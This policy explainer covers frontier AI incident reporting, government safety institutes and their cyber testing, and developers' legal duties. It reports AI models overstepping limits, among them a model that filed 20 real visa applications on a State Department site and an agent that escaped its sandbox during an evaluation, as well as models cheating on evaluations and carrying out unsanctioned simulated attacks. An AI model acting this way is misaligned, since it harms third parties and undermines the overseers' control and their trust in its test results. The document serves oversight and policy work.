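The US government took up incident reporting in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed more odd behaviour by a model. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, Hoefer writes. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, told developers to report incidents with their models at once and to repair any damage promptly. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary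 of war, in charge of designing a process for this.

Congress has passed no law that penalizes developers for refusing the demand. Developers may comply anyway, since few want a quarrel with the White House, but they would have no duty to keep complying under a later administration.

The day after the task force's first formal meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Hoefer reports that the practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Such an incident counts even if nobody outside the company notices any effect. An attack in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving does not count, because the agent did not compromise the controls on its own.

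By this definition, the Hugging Face breach was a control incident, and the visa applications appear to be one too. The definition doesn't depend on how much damage the agents did or whether they meant to deceive anyone, so it is much easier to apply than California's reporting trigger. The agencies also want developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. Copying this definition into law would be a reasonable way to amend SB 53.

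A pending US House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 25 June 2026. The department would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. It would also decide which models the law covers and set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers, so the companies that must report would influence how much the law achieves.

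### What other industries learn from reports

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They found that a reporting system can serve learning or accountability, but seldom does both well. Punishing a company requires compulsory reports to a body with enforcement powers, while learning from a mistake requires that the people who made it can describe it without severe consequences for themselves. They conclude that a country that wants both may need two systems.

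Mandatory reporting works best for large events that fit a definition. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that US cybersecurity policy has moved towards mandates after years of relying on standards and other soft law. Voluntary reporting can pick up events that no definition foresaw, but CSET found that in health care it missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. CSET recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reporting with a channel for the public and journalists, and using a common format so that the reports can be counted.

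Confidential reporting collects mistakes that people would otherwise hide. American pilots, for example, can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA removes names before sharing reports. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. An AI engineer who set up a sandbox carelessly might use a similar channel long before her employer's lawyers agreed to a formal report.

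AI incident reporting is likely to need several sources, as aviation reporting does, because the developer sees the model's logs, the deployer sees how staff used it, and only the patient knows about the overdose. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that US systems received reports on 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most of these reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Employees of the air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all the reports and added information to another 7%.

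Public databases already collect some AI incidents from press reports. The best known, the AI Incident Database, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures cited by Schwab and colleagues. The increase may reflect more harm, more AI use or more journalists looking for incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, the database's founder, McGregor (2026), writes that he had hoped companies would share their own records, but they mostly have not. He blames product liability, because a claimant's lawyer would ask for any careful written account of a failure in court.

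### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Safety engineers value near misses because they are so common. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated in 1931 that for every accident that caused a major injury, 300 caused no injury. Researchers have disputed his ratio ever since, but few doubt that near misses outnumber disasters and often share their causes.

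Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses anywhere in their sample. The EU's code of practice defines near misses, but the developer decides whether one matters. The AI Office is most likely to learn of a near miss through an update to the developer's safety documents, and only if it has seriously undermined the case that the model is safe. South Korea's guidelines are stricter on this one point, since a financial company should report as soon as an incident "may" occur.

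A developer in the EU thus holds nearly all the evidence of close calls and also decides whether anyone else needs to know about them. This is a serious weakness for frontier models, because near misses are most of the evidence available about loss of control before it causes a disaster.

### Who investigates

A report describes what a company believes happened. Somebody still has to find out whether the account is right and why the incident occurred.

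Under the AI Act, the provider has the main duty to investigate a serious incident involving a high-risk system. It must cooperate with the authority and may not alter the system in a way that would compromise a later inquiry. The AI Office can also use its own powers. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it found the documents both had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), which cites Euronews. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents of this kind, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Either way, the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to routinely share the lessons with their competitors.

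California investigated OpenAI without relying on the incident reporting duty. The attorney general opened an inquiry in September and later subpoenaed details of the company's model security, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November he sued. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are, and that its poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents it would never volunteer. But prosecutors look for proof that someone broke the law, and engineers tend to speak only through lawyers once a lawsuit starts.

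Aviation separates investigation from regulation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes their probable causes, but it cannot fine anybody or change the rules. People suing for damages can use the facts it finds as evidence, but not its conclusions. CSET recommends a similar independent board for significant AI incidents. The board would need staff who understand frontier models, and the right to examine models that developers regard as among their most valuable secrets. Its work might be easier than a crash investigator's in one respect, because it could run the model again if the developer had kept it.

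### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026 from a research organisation that studies AI governance, draws on the Hugging Face breach to propose seven changes to the rules in US states and the EU:

1. Require reports on near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
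3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it more reliable to trace an agent to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

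The breach directly supports most of these. It happened during an internal evaluation, so a rule limited to released products would have missed it. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 records, according to Axios, but spent days without knowing whose agent had broken in, and it might still not know if OpenAI had not come forward. There is also a good case for independent investigation, because OpenAI's voluntary summary left basic questions open. Arnold and Llerena list several, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

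A first report would take a frontier developer almost no effort, since it can be an email with a date and a summary, so the usual objection about the burden on companies is weak here. Arnold and Llerena suggest an initial short notice and a full report once the engineers have dealt with the emergency, with periodic reports for less urgent matters. Independent investigations and storing logs for years would cost considerably more, but the duties would fall on a small number of very large companies, and GovAI would reserve outside investigations for the more serious cases.

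The risk of over-reporting is a better objection, particularly to the recommendation on near misses. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt counted as a near miss, an authority could receive thousands of reports a week and overlook the serious ones. The federal practices limit the term to events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, which would exclude most cheating inside a sandbox. Developers could also count minor cases and submit the totals every few months. An authority would still need enough people to read the reports, and a state agency with three staff might be better off with fewer.

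Some of a detailed incident report has to stay confidential, because it may reveal trade secrets or describe a flaw that other attackers could use. Arnold and Llerena accept this but criticise state laws that restrict what an agency may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. Information about a danger to national security is of little use to an Illinois office that has no power to act on it. They also note that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the best questions about the breach once the basic facts were public. It would be sensible to give the authority full reports and, after a delay, publish an account without the dangerous details.

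Companies also fear that candid reports will be used against them, which is why GovAI proposes safe harbours. Under India's guidelines, reports to a planned national AI incident database would likewise carry no threat of penalty. But a careless company could then escape the consequences of its negligence by reporting it, while the people it harmed lost their best evidence. Aviation's compromise seems the right model. The law could keep the report itself out of court and reduce penalties for companies that disclose incidents promptly, but give no protection to those that conceal them. The logs, emails and test results would remain available to anyone with a valid claim.

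McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, because officials have handled those for decades and companies are less resistant to reporting them. That would be a reasonable start for a country with no incident reporting system. It would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but perhaps not the visa applications, which involved no hacking. It would certainly not cover a welfare office whose software wrongly labels people as fraudsters.

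## What can a national AI safety institute do without legal powers?

An authority can test a model to find out what it is able to do before the public gets it, whereas incident reports reveal a danger only after something has gone wrong. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to do this testing, but almost none can demand access to a model or stop its release. They test what developers agree to show them and rely on others to act on the results.

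When the UK government founded its institute in 2023, it argued that developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and that only governments can run national security tests because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model helps someone build a weapon, testers have to know which of its answers are right.

### How an institute tests a model

An institute needs no permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two recent Chinese open models this way and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

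A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so the institute needs the developer's agreement to test it. The developer decides which version the testers get, for how long, and whether its safeguards are switched off. Testing without safeguards matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out if somebody gets round the refusal.

The staff then choose what to test. AISI studies how much AI systems help with cyberattacks, how well safeguards work, whether systems can evade human control, and how they influence people's views, among other things. Some of the most useful tests are slow, such as human uplift tests, which measure what a model adds to what people could already do. Usually, one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. Schwab and colleagues found this kind of test in only two documents across their twenty jurisdictions,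 the EU's code of practice and AISI's description of its methods.

A low-budget test can make a model look safer than it is. Agents often achieve more with more computing power, and AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its staff cannot simply count successes.

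The tests can cause harm, as AISI found when its agents acted against real people and systems. The institute published an account of the incident and tightened its security, although no AI law required either.

After testing a system, the institute can tell the developer privately about any weakness so the company can fix it. The UK government (2025) says AISI already helps companies in this way before their systems are in wide use. The institute can also brief ministers and publish its results, but it cannot make anyone act on them.

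### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attacks). Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the models had to gain administrative control of its research systems without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contained no deliberately planted way in.

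| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | n/a | n/a |

Progress had been fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in only three of its ten attempts.

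The testing budget also matters, because a tester who stopped GPT-6 Astra after 40 hours would have recorded more than half of its successes as failures.

The run counts are small but fairly convincing. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 78%, it would still succeed twelve times out of twelve about once in twenty tries, so it probably succeeds at least that often. It is much less certain how well the models would do elsewhere. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the institute's caveats:

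- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what the public can do with them.
- Nobody was defending the network, although it ran automated protection.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.

Other limits may mean the tests understate what the models can do. AISI notes that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

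Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." At the median price, the model usage for all twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs cost about $2,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of five months of expert work. An institute's main expense is therefore likely to be the people who build tests, and they may have to build new ones more and more often.

### What the finding could compel

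According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model to the public about a week later, and AISI published its results about two weeks after that. AISI could not have delayed the launch, required stronger safeguards or made other developers submit their models to the same test. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says only that the institute expects to test other companies' models in future.

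The finding did support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under the company's safety framework, a model can reach this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. But OpenAI wrote this definition and decides how to respond when a model meets it. When it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming Astra model, OpenAI said it had scaled up the testing of its safeguards and security controls.

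The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. This advice was useful, and probably the most direct benefit to the public, but it left the work to potential victims.

Authorities with legal powers can use an institute's evidence to enforce the law. California can seek penalties from a large developer that does not follow its own published safety framework, so AISI's results might help to show which precautions OpenAI was obliged to take. The EU's AI Office, which can restrict a model or fine its provider, could also take the results into account, but AISI cannot require either authority to act.

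### Nine testing bodies

| Body | Legal basis | Money and staff | Access to models | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | No statute; part of government | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | By agreement, often before release | None |
| US: CAISI, now CAISSI | No statute of its own; part of the Commerce Department | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2024; very small staff | By agreement | None |
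| EU: AI Office | AI Act | More than 125 staff, most of them not testers | Can demand it | Can order measures and fine |
| Japan | Government decision; based at a public IT agency | About 30 staff in late 2025, with plans to expand | By agreement | None |
| Canada | No statute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | By agreement | None |
| South Korea | AI Framework Act lets the science minister run it | About 30 staff planned for 2025 | By agreement | None |
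| India | No statute; part of a national AI programme | About ₹205 million for the programme's whole safety strand | By agreement | None |
| Singapore | No statute; based at a university | S$50 million for its host centre from 2022 | By agreement | None |
| Australia | No statute; part of the industry department | About A$30 million announced in 2025 | By agreement | None |

The figures cover different years, and some include other work, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Still, AISI is clearly much larger than the other national institutes. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. By spring 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the science department that then ran it.

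South Korea is an exception because its institute has a basis in law but no power over developers. Such a statute may protect an institute from abolition without helping it get access to a model.

The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the UK's institute lacks, but it has less capacity to evaluate models. Schwab and colleagues note that the Commission has only committed to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. Until then, the Office may depend heavily on developers' own tests and on outside contractors.

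### How easily a government can redirect an institute

In May 2026 the American centre announced agreements to test models from Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind before release, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*. It had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the testing focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

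On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the country's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. It also set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for this preview, but the final order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The standards organisation ANSI (2026) notes that the order authorises no compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

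Press reports that month said CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep working and publish where possible. He pointed out that its public evaluations had revealed security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them.

The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the White House had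 asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some of the centre's work has continued. In October, the company Scale AI published a test of models' chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

It makes sense to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of what a model knows about weapons could help people who would misuse it. But a hospital choosing a model learns nothing from a classified test, and outside researchers cannot check the test for mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith".

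The British government also reorganised its institute without a new law. In July it broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, so urgent findings may reach a decision-maker sooner. But the Cabinet Office also leads the civil service's adoption of AI, which could make it less receptive to critical findings.

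A statute would only partly protect against this kind of change, because a president can also leave the top job at a statutory agency empty. But a legal duty to publish would have forced the White House to ask Congress to change the law or defend its secrecy in court.

### Evaluation rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, in sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow an independent third party to do the assessment. These groups overlap because some documents offer a choice.

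Four of the six binding provisions require someone to carry out an evaluation, but only two of those apply to the company that built the model. These are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, which tells companies only to make an effort to have high-impact systems certified. The Korean article's weak wording is probably why the paper also says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers.

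Most provisions that name a test set no standard for passing it, so a company could run the recommended safety test, get an alarming result and still comply fully with the document.

The paper groups the jurisdictions into four families:

- Binding duties on developers: only the EU is in this family. Providers of the largest models must test them adversarially, which means trying to make them misbehave, and the AI Office can penalise those that do not. Even here, the provider may do the testing itself.
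- The state as evaluator: in the UK, Japan and Canada, government bodies build the capacity to test and companies take part by agreement. Japan also uses its purchasing power, since firms that sell generative AI to the government must meet testing requirements before release and again after a major update.
- Published methods: Singapore and India explain in detail how to test models, but nobody has to follow the instructions. Singapore's government has undertaken to test frontier models itself.
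- Borrowed authority: in Australia and the United Arab Emirates, the rules with real force come from bodies that already had a hold over the organisation. The Emirates' central bank, for example, expects banks to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year.

Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would put those countries in the first family, but two Chilean experts told the researchers they expected their country's bill not to advance in its present form. Peru, South Africa, Switzerland and Taiwan have no provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI.

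Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. This may understate what some countries can do. A banking supervisor could order a bank to stop using a model after reading an institute's report, even though the institute could not. Most countries, however, don't require anyone to read the report and respond.

### Short and uneven access

Developers have not always given testers the access they promised. Politico reported in April 2024 that several companies had yet to give the UK institute the pre-release access they had agreed to the previous autumn. In 2025 Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public, and sixty British lawmakers complained that the company had broken a safety pledge.

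Private evaluators have similar trouble. METR, a non-profit, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and warned that its testing had been brief and had used simple tools. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, whereas some had spent months on GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can speed up tests that a computer can run and mark, but it does not help with a human uplift study, which needs volunteers.

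The version that testers receive may also differ from later ones. After publishing its pre-release results for Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a version saved later in the model's development. It was the first to complete both of the cyber ranges that the institute used at the time. A regulator who relied on the first report would have underestimated the model.

### What the institutes share

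Nine countries and the EU founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice in testing. Its members mainly share methods. In a joint exercise in 2025, they tested how to evaluate AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so a new institute does not have to write its own.

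Institutes sometimes cooperate more closely in pairs. A 2024 agreement between the UK and the US covered access to models and exchanges of staff, and the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. This July they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The UK's newer agreement with Australia is more modest and covers best practice and research findings.

When one member of the network gains the right to test a model, the other members do not gain it too. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* proposes that institutes become "trusted nodes" that use common methods and reporting standards, with regional networks for places that now depend on tests from a few rich countries. Common methods would make results easier to compare, and testing in more languages might reveal failures that English-speaking testers miss. But each institute would still have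 to negotiate with OpenAI or Google on its own unless the network started to bargain as a group.

### Should testers have legal powers?

A developer may be more open with an institute that cannot punish it. The developer has to share a model without safeguards and, ideally, explain where the model is weak. Its lawyers would probably advise against this if the institute could use the answers to fine it. Having no enforcement role may also help an institute recruit. AISI's senior researchers have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and many such people would rather do research than prepare legal cases. Testing can also start quickly, because nobody has to issue a formal demand or wait for an appeal.

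AISI's record supports this argument up to a point. It has access agreements with the major frontier developers and has been willing to embarrass them. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. But it is hard to know why companies cooperate. They may value the free expertise, or they may fear that Parliament would otherwise make cooperation compulsory, in which case the voluntary system depends on that threat.

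Voluntary access is weak because the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to agree to it. Even a cooperative company can hand over its model late, as Google did, when a rival is about to release something. An institute that complains too strongly may get less access next time.

A law could give an institute the right to test models without making it an enforcer. The law could require developers to provide their most capable models for a fixed period before release, with safeguards off, and to say whether the final version differs from the tested one. A separate regulator would receive the findings and have to respond publicly by a deadline. Companies would probably become somewhat less candid, because they would know the regulator would see the findings. I think the law would still be worthwhile in a country that developers cannot easily ignore. The institute would keep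 its technical staff, and companies that already cooperate would have little new to do.

The AI Office does both testing and enforcement, so its experience could eventually show how much less candid developers are with a tester that can also fine them. It is too early to tell, because the Office gained its enforcement powers over models only in August 2026.

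## What must AI developers do by law, and who can stop a dangerous model?

A testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute can find that a model is dangerous, but it cannot delay the release. A growing number of laws put duties on frontier developers, but most only require a company to describe its own precautions and follow them, and very few let a government stop a model.

### Four duties that most frontier laws share

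*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules for frontier developers: six US state bills, the EU's code of practice, the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers should write and publish a safety framework, assess each model's risks and take steps to reduce them.

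Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. The developer's safety framework, written months earlier, lists the severe risks the developer tests for and how much danger it will accept. The framework might require extra safeguards for any model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. In the risk assessment, the developer tests the new model and judges whether it can do this. If it can, the developer might block certain questions or let only approved laboratories use the model. Outsiders can read the framework, usually without the parts that would reveal trade secrets or help an attacker.

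Nearly all nine also require developers to protect a model's weights (the numbers set during training) from theft. CSIS was surprised that Anthropic's proposal did not.

Officials do little of the checking. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, review it every year and report on each new frontier model when they release it, but the state does not approve these documents. The attorney general can seek penalties if a company breaks its own framework or makes false claims about its risks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while public bodies verify what they claim. Public verification is still incomplete, since the report also finds that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

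Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law sets no safety standard of its own. A company can change a commitment it finds inconvenient by publishing an updated policy, although it has to explain the change. The advocacy group preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed, which banned the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, but New York dropped the ban from the final law.

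The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, instead calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is persuasive for technical matters, such as which biology test to run, but less so for a rule like the ban New York dropped, which would not go out of date when a new kind of model appeared.

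Companies' own frameworks have been unimpressive so far. CSIS cites a rating by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. These ratings mostly predate the laws, so they cannot show whether a legal duty improves companies' practices.

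### Who audits the developer

An independent auditor could do the checking that officials don't. Lawmakers in New York and California put mandatory outside reviews into their bills and then removed them, in New York after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its requirement in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Large developers will need an audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit.

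The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the idea in New York, arguing that audits would add "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety" and that even the EU lets companies assess themselves. The claim about the EU is only partly right. According to CSIS, companies that sign the EU's code of practice must use outside evaluators unless a model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. Qualified evaluators are so scarce that companies may often use the second exception.

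Companies with more than $500 million in revenue should be able to afford an annual audit. A more serious problem is that an auditor who checks a company against its own framework may give a clean report to a company that promised very little. The company may also be the auditor's customer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft federal bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But an evaluator might still be lenient with a company whose contract it hoped to renew.

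Illinois tries to deal with this by putting duties on the auditors too. CSIS warns that the threat of penalties could drive away small research groups, which do much of the best independent testing.

The White House has since moved faster than Illinois. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Congress has not set a penalty for refusing.

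### Six sets of rules compared

| Rules | Who has the main duties | Thresholds | Registration or filing | Outside audit | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 10^25 operations, or the Commission's decision; no revenue test | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold | Expected under the voluntary code, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
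| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 10^26 operations; large means over $500 million in revenue | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Same as California | Register with a new state office | Optional | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
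| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Same as California | Assessments of internal use go to a state agency | Every year from 2028 | Similar to the other two states | January 2027 |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | Developers of the largest models; companies that offer high-impact or generative AI | 10^26 operations for the safety duties | Send results of safety measures to the science ministry | None; certification encouraged | 30 million won | January 2026 |
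| China, generative AI measures | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | None | File the service with the internet regulator, with a safety assessment | Company may assess itself | Set by other laws, such as those on data | August 2023 |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three American laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement. It also notes that OpenAI has endorsed this pattern, calling it "reverse federalism". Late amendments made New York's law more like California's, and Gluck (2026) sets them out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some state AI laws may face federal challenges under a 2025 executive order.

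The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers many more models. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) had used more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen others had used between 10^25 and 10^26. All of them would be in the EU's strictest tier, but on CSIS's reading the American laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI. Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates, because developers seldom publish how many operations their models used.

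Computation is also a rough measure of danger. When California's governor vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. The EU deals with this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold. An early draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report on risky small developers, but only the legislature could have extended the law to cover them.

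Revenue thresholds have a different gap. A start-up with billions in investment but no revenue would escape the heavier duties in all three states, even if it had the most capable model in the world.

South Korea's Framework Act (the AI Basic Act) covers both frontier models and everyday AI. Developers of models above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Companies that offer high-impact AI, for example in lending or health care, must manage risks and provide human oversight, and users must be able to tell when they are dealing with generative AI. Large foreign companies need a representative in the country. The science minister can investigate a suspected violation and order a company to stop it. But a company that defies the order risks a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), which is too small to matter to a frontier developer. The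 government also promised not to collect fines for at least the first year.

China's rules apply to services more than to models. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has to test it and file the results before launch. An official standard lists 31 risks, from political content to discrimination and commercial wrongdoing, and a service passes only if reviewers find at least 90% of a sample of its answers acceptable. The rules don't cover research that a company does not offer to the public, so the filing process might not catch a model that is dangerous inside the laboratory. But the process does give the state an effective way to stop a launch. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says that registration in China grew into licensing, which now gives the government a veto over what AI products may tell people.

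### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees who can speak up without losing their jobs might reveal that their company skipped a test, which a published framework would not show. CSIS found whistleblower protection in seven of the nine sets of rules it compared, and calls it a cheap and effective safeguard. New York removed it from the RAISE Act, although the state's general labour law still protects workers who report a serious danger to public safety.

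SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. To be protected under SB 53, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

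If the company punishes an employee for making a report, she can ask a court for an urgent order and recover her legal costs. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This helps her because the company holds most of the records about why it punished her.

The EU's whistleblowing directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects a wider group that includes contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report a breach inside the company or to an authority, and they can go public if nobody acts on the report or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. An employer that dismisses them has to prove it had a reason other than the report.

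On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

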